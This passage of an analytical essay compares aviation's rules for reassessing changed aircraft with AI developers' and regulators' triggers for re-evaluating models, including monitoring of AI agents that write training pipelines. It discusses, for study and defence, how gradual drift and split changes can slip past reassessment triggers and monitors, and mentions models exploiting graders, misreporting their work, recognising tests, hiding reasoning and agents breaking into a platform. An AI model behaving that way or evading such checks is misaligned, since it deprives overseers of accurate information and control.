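OpenAI chose a shorter interval, planning to evaluate its models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set a goal of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.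 The three companies were measuring roughly the same quantity, so the range from twofold to sixfold suggests that each chose its interval by judgement.

Anthropic revised its trigger in October 2024, and the revised form is the most like the aviation rule. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it could not measure such improvements precisely. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

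The choice of comparison matters a great deal here. Suppose a developer makes five updates, each of which raises effective compute by 40 per cent:

| Update | Increase over previous version | Increase since last comprehensive assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 2 | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 3 | 1.4x | 2.7x |
| 4 | 1.4x | 3.8x |
| 5 | 1.4x | 5.4x |

The fifth update triggers a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic had compared each version with the one before, no update of this size would have triggered one. The count comes from comparing two versions directly, so it already includes compounding, and nobody has to choose between adding and multiplying percentages, as they do for an airliner's weight.

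A comprehensive assessment had four parts: mapping how someone could misuse the model, testing it, checking that the testers had drawn out its full abilities, and forecasting how much it might improve before the next assessment. Anthropic aimed to finish in about a month. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was safely below the danger thresholds. If they could not show that it was, the company had to treat the model as having crossed a threshold and strengthen its safeguards.

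In a page recording the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it completed one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, a minor delay. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed around the sixfold buffer. The company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Each reassessment takes skilled people's time, so a more sensitive trigger can produce worse assessments.

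A comment on *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* pointed out that the wording left unclear whether the three-month clock ran during training. After the 2024 revision, a critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, not to do an assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee disputed this, but the critic had a point, because a deadline can slip if it takes effect only when someone checks whether it has passed.

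### What developers require now

Anthropic dropped both the fourfold and the six-month trigger when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, reassessment mainly follows a schedule. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal models whose risks significantly exceed those in an earlier report. The internal models covered include at least those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

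Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than all models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It also publishes one when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, from automated research or from pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic must publish the analysis of an internal model within 30 days of that finding, regardless of when its staff started using the model.

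Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026), the company compared a new public model with the models in the most recent Risk Report. Version 3.4 also counts models analysed in a system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model, or in any other public analysis. Suppose, for illustration, that "significantly" means 15 points on some scale, that the last Risk Report covered a model at 100, and that later releases score 108 and 116, each with a system card that analyses its risks. The second release is 16 points above the model in the Risk Report but only 8 above the previous release, so it would trigger a separate analysis under version 3.0 but not under version 3.4.

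The system cards would contain risk analyses, and the next Risk Report would cover every public model, so this is less serious than it looks. The newer wording mainly saves Anthropic from publishing the same analysis twice. But each system card may describe a small step from the one before, and nobody has to describe the cumulative change for up to six months.

In 2023 a warning could oblige Anthropic to pause training. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report explaining whether the benefits justify the risks, and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it says it may pause in other cases too. Its main justification for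 limiting the commitment is that if one developer stopped alone, less careful ones might set the pace.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, describes a further justification. Crossing a threshold used to lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Aircraft manufacturers have the same incentive when they classify their own changes. Lighter consequences reduce this temptation, but they also reduce what the trigger achieves.

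One threshold in Anthropic's current policy still uses a fixed point in the past, which doesn't move up with each release. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress in AI reaches twice its former rate and automation is a plausible cause. The second test compares the current rate with both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate observed without significant help from AI. But this test measures the speed of progress, not the safety of any particular model, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

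OpenAI also moved away from its compute interval. It explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that models were now improving "sometimes without major new training runs", which called for more frequent, automated tests. Under *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), new assessments apply to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. These deployments include significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

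In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was also rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. An incident and a preliminary test result triggered the reassessment, and neither depended on how much training had changed since an earlier version.

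OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a trigger based on access. A model begins in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in isolated computer environments. It may then move to internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. Each move requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation oversees it. The company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model that gains new powers to act by moving to another stage is therefore reviewed even if its training has barely changed, but a long series of updates within one stage does not by itself require another review.

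Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also dropped the fixed interval. The company assesses the first external release of a new model, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change to a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, after the system is on the market or in service. The change must either affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. The term is easy to confuse with aviation's "substantial change", which requires a new type certificate.

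Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that has been substantially modified must put it through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out this procedure itself. A customer or other company that makes the modification takes over the provider's duties. Changes are judged against the initial conformity assessment, so the baseline stays fixed until someone repeats the assessment. A system that continues to learn can change without a new assessment if the provider planned and documented the changes in advance. This resembles the FAA's treatment of user-modifiable software, although the Act does not limit planned changes to functions that don't affect safety.

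The Act treats general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, separately. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 10²³ if it does not.

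For example, if the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵. If three companies modify the model in turn, each using 4 × 10²⁴ operations, together they use 1.2 × 10²⁵, or 40 per cent of the original, but each uses only about 13 per cent. Read literally, the criterion applies to each company's own modification, so none of the three becomes a provider. Aviation has a similar gap between independent supplemental type certificates.

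The original developer keeps its duties even if it makes many small updates, because the Commission treats everything it does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The rules on reassessment are in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. For a model with systemic risk, a signatory writes a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The code's examples of such grounds include further training, access to new tools, new uses, serious incidents and evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable.

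If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must complete the full risk assessment before it releases the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this report if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

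A reference model must have been through the full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared. A model that skipped the full assessment because it resembled the reference therefore can't become the reference for the next model. This prevents a developer from moving the point of comparison forward in small steps without a full assessment.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications, so a company that builds on a smaller model can reach the threshold through successive changes. The threshold determines which models the law covers, but it doesn't determine when a developer must reassess a model.

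California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer does not follow its own framework, so the method it chooses is legally enforceable. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow much the same approach.

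This flexibility is sensible for a young technology, but it lets each developer choose both the threshold and the point of comparison. One company could measure changes from the last model it fully assessed and another from last month's release, and both could comply.

Large developers in California must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The duty applies even if no model has changed.

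### Objections to compute as a measure

Critics of compute thresholds point out that a better algorithm can produce a more dangerous model from the same hardware. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, but it lacks the main advantage of raw compute, which is that an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Estimates of effective compute depend on which tests the developer chooses. If those tests measure coding and science, a change that makes a model much better at manipulating people may barely affect the estimate.

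Models also improve considerably after the main training run through fine-tuning, better instructions or access to tools, all of which use relatively little compute. Anthropic added its calendar trigger partly for this reason. The Commission did not pair its one-third criterion with a calendar trigger, though it presents the figure only as an indicator of a significant change.

A half-trained model may perform worse than its compute suggests because it has not yet been fine-tuned. Anthropic originally addressed this by fine-tuning models specially for tests during training and relying on the sixfold buffer. By 2024 it had concluded that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

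The most important objection to using these triggers for training changes is that they can miss changes in how a model tends to behave. For example, a developer could alter the training data in a way that makes a model less honest but no more capable, and its effective compute would stay the same. The triggers in the earlier policies were meant mainly to detect dangerous abilities, for which performance is a reasonable measure. The code of practice also lists changes in a model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, among the reasons to update a report.

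People who defend the use of raw compute in law generally treat it as a first filter. It is easy to count and available before training ends, and a regulator can use it to decide which models to examine more closely. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the AI Act, that this framework relies on legal compute thresholds while its Preparedness Framework does not.

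### Comparing the triggers with aviation

The table sets the main triggers beside the changed product rule.

| Trigger | What somebody measures | Point of comparison | Threshold | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed product rule | Effect of a major change and earlier related ones | Last upgrade of the rules for that area | Configuration, construction or assumptions change; over 10% for an airliner's weight | Applicant proposes, authority decides | Latest rules for the change and affected areas, with exceptions |
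| Anthropic, 2024 to February 2026 | Effective compute and time | Last comprehensively assessed model | 4x or six months | Anthropic | Comprehensive assessment |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Effective compute in training | Earlier point in training | 2x | OpenAI | New tests |
| Anthropic, current regular report | Time | Previous Risk Report | Three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | New Risk Report |
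| Anthropic, current extra analysis | Capability, or risk for internal models | All models already analysed publicly | "Significantly" greater | Anthropic | Published analysis |
| OpenAI, current stage review | Safety of model and safeguards | None fixed | Move to wider access | OpenAI | Safety review before the move |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance and purpose | Initial conformity assessment | Unplanned change that affects either | Provider, subject to enforcement | New conformity assessment |
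| AI Act, modified general-purpose models | Compute used for modification | Original model | More than one third | Modifier, subject to enforcement | Modifier takes on provider's duties |
| Code of practice | Whether the case for accepting the risk still holds | Current Model Report | Case materially undermined, or six months for top models | Developer, with reports to the AI Office | Updated report |
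| California and New York | Extent of modification | An existing model | Set by developer | Developer, subject to enforcement | Transparency report |

Anthropic's former trigger counted accumulated changes most explicitly, and it was stricter than aviation in one respect, because it did not exclude minor changes from the count. The code of practice also covers accumulated changes, provided that the developer keeps checking its current model against the whole justification. If engineers check only whether the latest update undermined the justification, a hundred updates can each pass even though together they undermine it.

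The AI Act's test for high-risk systems is more like the testing of aircraft software, because the modified system must meet the same requirements as the original. Splitting a change into smaller ones therefore helps the provider only if the check of each one is incomplete.

Splitting a large change into smaller ones to avoid reassessment is easiest under the one-third criterion when several companies share the work, and under California's law if a developer compares each version only with its predecessor. Splitting could also avoid the extra analysis Anthropic currently requires, but the regular Risk Report limits the delay to six months. OpenAI's stage reviews are harder to avoid this way because even a series of tiny updates must pass a review before the model reaches the public.

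Developers cannot avoid a calendar trigger by splitting a large change into smaller ones. But the interval between reports stays the same when development speeds up, so each report would then cover more change. Anthropic illustrates its research threshold with effective compute growing ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year at double the pace. In the normal year, effective compute grows threefold in six months, which is below the old fourfold trigger. At double the pace, it grows ninefold in six months and passes the fourfold trigger in less than four months.

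Most of the legal triggers depend on release, so they do not cover models that a company uses only internally. Under the AI Act, a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside the rules for general-purpose models if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that helps train a commercial successor meets this description. California's periodic summaries cover internal use, as do Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies. Anthropic also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, partly to find training processes or data that conflict with its published principles for its models.

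An internal AI model can write the code and choose the data for its successor before any trigger based on public release applies. Aviation gives little guidance on this kind of internal use, because a prototype airliner does not help design the next one.

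## A chain of AI-made training changes under aviation-style rules

Aviation's way of counting changes could cover the changes AI systems make to a training pipeline only if somebody records and checks those changes and can measure their effects on the model.

### How much of the work AI systems do

By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

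These figures cover the whole codebase, so they are only a rough guide to how much of the training pipeline AI systems now write. They also leave out new training data, altered settings and adjusted graders (the programs that score a model's answers during training), any of which can change the resulting model. A test that Anthropic repeats with each new model is closer to pipeline work. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In this kind of work, the correctness checks serve the same purpose as an aircraft's certification basis, and a rewrite can change anything they don't test.

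AI systems are also doing a growing share of AI research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

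Nearly all these numbers come from the developer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University warned in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. There is now one outside check, by the testing organisation METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. Readers can't examine most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent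 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Other AI systems do most of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic ran it over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website. That is useful, but those bugs had all caused visible incidents, and a change that slightly worsens a model's behaviour may never cause one. Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

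A separate system checks each of the agents' actions before it takes effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Mint reported that Anthropic designed the monitoring to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents as well as immediate threats. Even so, an agent can make an edit that is legitimate as an action but makes the model slightly worse.

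### Safety cases for training

Researchers have borrowed the safety case from older safety-critical industries. The definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) ties the argument to one way of deploying a system, and the one in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties it to a given context. Neither definition specifies how much the system can change before the argument no longer covers it. The changed product rule is meant to address that question for aircraft.

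In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something closer to a change procedure. It calls for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", so it also covers runs that have already started. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards its better attempts. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

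The documentation would cover three layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, confining it to isolated computer environments, and monitoring it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would search their training data for tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels of such recognition that would block further progress. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage, not internal or external deployment.

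Much of the proposal concerns who can block a training run. As 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the safety case's argument is valid. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, OpenAI would start a plan to pause every run that relies on it.

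All of this is stricter than aviation's treatment of minor changes, which a company may approve itself while keeping the evidence on file. The weakness is that only a definite event, such as an unanswered alarm or a newly found hole, would reopen the safety case. The published accounts describe no limit on the accumulated effect of ordinary edits, so a run could begin with a sound safety case and go through hundreds of edits without anyone having to review the case again.

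By November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) reports that the company had already added a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use of its Astra model. An evaluation at that point examines the combined effect of all earlier edits. Whether it detects a gradual decline depends on whether the evaluators compare the model with a fixed earlier version or only check whether it passes.

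### Sixty small changes

Suppose a developer scores a model's risk by the share of test runs in which it does something forbidden, such as trying to reach a part of the network that is closed to it. The original version scores 5 per cent. AI agents then make 60 changes to the training pipeline, and each raises the score by 0.5 per cent of its current value. The developer does a full reassessment whenever the score has risen by more than 10 per cent. How often that happens depends on which earlier version the score is compared with.

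| Compared with | Increase visible at change 60 | When the 10% trigger fires |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 0.5% | Never |
| Last full reassessment | 10.5% | Changes 20, 40 and 60 |
| Original version | 34.9% | Change 20 and every change after it |

Twenty changes multiply the score by 1.005²⁰, or 1.105, and 60 multiply it by 1.005⁶⁰, or 1.349, so the final model does something forbidden in about 6.7 per cent of runs. Adding the percentages instead of compounding them would give a total increase of 30 per cent. It would also put the increase at exactly 10 per cent after change 20, so a trigger set at "more than 10 per cent" would fire one change late. As with the airliner whose weight increases of 9 and 10 per cent counted as 19, the changes have to be judged by their total, but here each step is far too small for anyone to notice on its own.

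Comparing each model with the one last fully reassessed leads to three reviews in 60 changes. Each set of reviewers sees a model only 10.5 per cent worse than the last one accepted. If they accept it because the difference is small, three careful reviews will have approved a total rise of 35 per cent.

Comparing with the original prevents this but is a poor trigger because it would fire 41 times, and people would soon ignore it. It works better as a ceiling. If the argument for the model's safety holds only while the score stays below 6.25 per cent, the ceiling is 25 per cent above the original, and change 45 crosses it. The developer then has to undo some changes or write a new safety case from the beginning, much as a substantial change to an aircraft needs a new type certificate.

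It may seem artificial that all 60 changes push the same way, since random effects would mostly cancel. Selection can supply the direction. Imagine that agents propose many edits, each with a random effect on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) and on the risk score, and that the effects follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The typical effect on risk is 1 per cent up or down, and its correlation with the benchmark effect is 0.5. The agents keep the half of the edits with the better benchmark results. On average those edits lie 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so the average accepted edit raises the risk score by:

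0.5 × 0.8 × 1% = 0.4%

After 60 accepted edits, the expected rise is about 27 per cent, although nobody chose an edit because it was risky. Some correlation of this kind is plausible, because a model that learns to exploit flaws in its grader will score better with that grader and may also learn to cheat elsewhere. Its strength in real pipelines would have to be measured, and if the correlation is zero, the drift disappears.

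#### Why single steps vanish in the noise

With 10,000 test runs of each version, the developer in the example can't detect a rise of 0.5 per cent. Change 1 moves the score from 5.000 to 5.025 per cent, but the difference between two measured scores has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of about 0.31 percentage points, 12 times the real change. To distinguish the versions reliably, the developer would need the real change to equal two standard errors, which takes about 6 million runs of each.

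When the original is compared directly with version 20, the true difference is 0.52 points, and about 14,500 runs of each version are enough to detect it. After change 60, the difference is 1.74 points, more than five times the standard error even with 10,000 runs. The difference grows with each change, while the noise in a direct comparison stays nearly the same.

Adding up separately measured steps doesn't work nearly as well. If the developer tests both versions afresh for each of the 60 comparisons, the errors accumulate, and the total has a standard error of about 2.6 points, larger than the 1.74-point change it is meant to detect. Recording each step as "no significant difference" and entering zero is even worse. Sixty such entries, each correct, add up to zero even though the model has become a third more likely to misbehave. Aviation's phrase "no appreciable effect" could lead to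 the same mistake.

For a direct comparison, the developer must keep the old model working and run both models on the same tests, including tests written after the old model was made. Noise also causes false alarms: with 10,000 runs and no real change, the measured score will exceed the 10 per cent limit in about one comparison in 20. A developer who checks after every edit will therefore need larger tests, or a rule that a second set of runs must confirm the result before a full reassessment begins.

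### A scheme that counts every change

The workable scheme sketched below follows from these numbers and from the weak points of the aviation rule. Its figures only illustrate how the parts fit together.

The first requirement is a log that records, for each change, what an agent altered, which version of which model made the alteration, and which part of the pipeline it touched (data, code, objectives, settings or checks). The log must also record where each model's output was used. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese report on OpenAI's guidelines, mentions a requirement that developers be able to easily find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading answers, so that they can remove its influence. Without those entries, an engineer who discovers that version 12 was dishonest cannot tell whether version 30 learned from its answers. All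 the agents working on a pipeline must write to the same log, because separate logs for each team would recreate the gap between independent supplemental type certificates.

The pipeline's parts are good headings for the log, but they are a poor basis for limits. A weight limit makes sense for an airliner because weight is a property of the finished aircraft. The corresponding properties of a model are its abilities and its behaviour, and an edit to any part of the pipeline may affect all of them. So the developer sets limits for areas of behaviour and measures each against the model that last had a full reassessment. Here is how five such areas might look after a few weeks of changes:

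| Area | Rise since last full reassessment | Limit | Share of limit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | 7% | 10% | 0.7 |
| False reports about its own work | 8% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Exploiting flaws in graders | 6% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Reasoning that monitors cannot follow | 7% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Success at cyberattacks | 4% | 20% | 0.2 |

No area has reached its limit, but four have used more than half of theirs. The weaknesses could also reinforce each other, since a model that breaks rules slightly more often and reports its work slightly less honestly is harder to catch. In a joint test, the developer adds up the share of its limit that each area has used and does a full reassessment if the sum exceeds, say, 2.5. Here the sum is 3.0, so a full reassessment is needed. The developer counts an improvement in any area as zero instead of subtracting it, because better honesty, for example, doesn't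 make a gain in cyberattack skill harmless.

The joint test is sensitive to noise because it counts only increases, so chance falls don't offset chance rises. If every area had the 5 per cent starting rate of the earlier example, a 10 per cent limit and 10,000 runs per version, noise alone would add about 1.2 to the sum, or about 0.4 with 100,000 runs. The developer could also set the threshold by comparing the reference model with itself many times, to see how high the sum goes when nothing has changed.

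The model at the last full reassessment is the reference, and the developer stores it with its tests, its safety case and the log up to that date. Only another full reassessment can replace it, not a partial review of one area or the passage of time. The developer also keeps the original version, from which the ceiling is measured. Comparing new versions only with the original would cause constant alarms, and comparing them only with the reference would put no limit on total drift.

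Finally, something other than the author of a change has to classify it. The classifier reads the edit itself, not the author's summary, and decides which tests to run immediately and whether a person must approve the edit before it takes effect. Any edit to the tests, the monitors or the log goes to a person for approval. The class affects only when and how thoroughly a change is reviewed, and every change counts towards the limits. In aviation, by contrast, a design change classified as minor drops out of the calculation.

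Independent checkers are hard to obtain. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of harmful edits and their errors are unrelated, both miss 1 per cent of them. If the second is a copy of the first, both miss 10 per cent. Anthropic's automated reviewer has this problem because Claude reviews code that Claude mostly wrote. A model from another company would be more independent, but developers are reluctant to show a competitor's model how they train their own. The stored reference model is an easy compromise. Changes since the last reassessment have not affected it, but it keeps any blind spots it had then. People can then check a random sample of its decisions, including some edits it classified as harmless.

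### Effects that nobody can read from the edit

Change impact analysis depends on tracing what an edit affects, but engineers cannot trace the effects of new training data through a model. For example, adding a thousand examples of polite customer service might make a model more agreeable, and so more likely to tell a user that a failed task succeeded. A description of the edit would not reveal this effect.

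The scheme answers this by measuring the finished model instead of relying on the description. It treats the whole model as affected, which is the default that the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended for aircraft after the 737 MAX accidents. Tracing is still useful afterwards. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks researchers to investigate serious misbehaviour with ablations, in which they remove one element of training and see whether the behaviour goes away. If a single edit among 60 caused a jump, they can retrain with half the edits, see which half contains that edit, and divide again. Six rounds are enough, because 2⁶ is 64. This search fails if the harm came from 60 equal contributions, and retraining a very large model six times would be expensive, so in practice they would use smaller models and hope that the result carries over.

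A worse problem with measurement is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. OpenAI's proposed limit on such recognition is sensible, but it relies on detecting the recognition. If a chain of changes makes a model better at hiding what it notices, every measured area can stay flat while the risk rises, and comparing the model with any earlier version does not solve this. The best available answer, though less satisfactory than the answers to the other objections to the transfer, is to add the monitors' ability to follow the model's reasoning to the measured areas and give it a strict limit, so that the developer gets a warning before the other measurements become unreliable.

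Small edits with large effects are easier to deal with because the scheme counts effects. One edit that raises a score by 50 per cent crosses the limit, just as 60 edits do together. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging flag. A rule based on the size of the edit would have allowed that flag.

The flag's failure was also easy to notice because it caused a crash, whereas rare behaviour can go unseen. If a model never misbehaves in 10,000 test runs, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Anthropic's agents make more than a billion decisions a month, so conduct far too rare to appear in such a test could still occur often. The change count can't cover these cases, which is a reason to keep the safety case's sandboxes and live monitoring in force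 whatever the count is.

### A standard to comply with again

When an aircraft change is significant, the manufacturer must meet the latest amendment of the certification standards in the affected areas. An AI developer has no equivalent of part 25 to meet when a training change activates its trigger, and a trigger that leads only to more testing may achieve little.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, describes a proposal for common limits by OpenAI's chief executive and president. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

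The suggested measure is perplexity, or pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so agents could rewrite every grader in that stage and the loss would stay the same. A limit on loss may help pace the industry, but it cannot serve as the standard for a chain of changes to the later stages of training. InfoCom adds that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's, which come from its internal code.

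Counting accumulated change requires less agreement between companies, because each developer compares its model with its own earlier model. Two companies can use different tests and both get a meaningful answer. When the count reaches the trigger level, someone has to show that each premise of the safety case still holds for the current model. If the case assumes that monitors notice 95 per cent of forbidden actions, that figure has to be measured again, even if no edit changed the monitors. The sensors that fed MCAS likewise needed a new assessment, although they had not been altered.

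The developer still writes the criteria for judging its own models, and may be tempted to change them when a model falls short. The certification basis suggests a partial remedy. The developer would freeze the criteria, with a version number, when it adopts a reference model, and judge every change by that version until the next full reassessment. The reassessment would use the latest criteria, and outside reviewers would see the old and new versions side by side. OpenAI's dissent report would be a natural place to ask why a criterion had become easier. These steps don't show whether the original criteria were good enough, a question that aviation settles through public rulemaking, often after accidents.

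### Review that keeps pace

Anthropic used to allow about a month for a comprehensive assessment. If a reassessment takes four weeks and is due after every 20 changes, the developer can sustain five changes a week. With 30,000 agents at work, the pipeline may well receive more than five changes an hour. Even at 30 changes a week, each reassessment would have to take less than five days.

Letting the agents keep working during the review doesn't help, because they can reach the limit again before it ends. Suppose reviewers start on version 20 and the pipeline has reached version 40 by the time they finish. The new reference is version 20, the model they examined, so the pipeline is already at the limit when they sign. A developer who instead restarted the count on the signing date would leave 20 changes out of the count.

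The best reply is that most changes presumably have effects much smaller than 0.5 per cent. The scheme counts measured drift, not the number of edits, so 10,000 harmless changes use up none of the allowance. If the agents reduce drift, for instance by discarding edits that raise any risk score, reviews become less frequent. Reviews triggered by effect also come sooner when the work speeds up, unlike reviews on a fixed schedule.

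Machines can also do part of the reassessment, such as running tests overnight and drafting the comparison of each premise with the evidence, so that people can concentrate on the premises where the measurements changed. Human approval could still become a bottleneck and be hurried, which Anthropic's experience with code review makes likely. Computing power is another constraint, because tests with hundreds of thousands of runs would compete for the share given to safety work. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that this share was about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, although the company cautions that safety research can take much time and little computing.

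If review still falls behind, the rule requires the changes to wait. Developers have accepted delays in some cases, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reported that OpenAI had paused training, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position has a strong reason to raise its limits just when they begin to constrain it, so a limit that outsiders cannot see is unlikely to last under much competition.

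### Misclassified and divided changes

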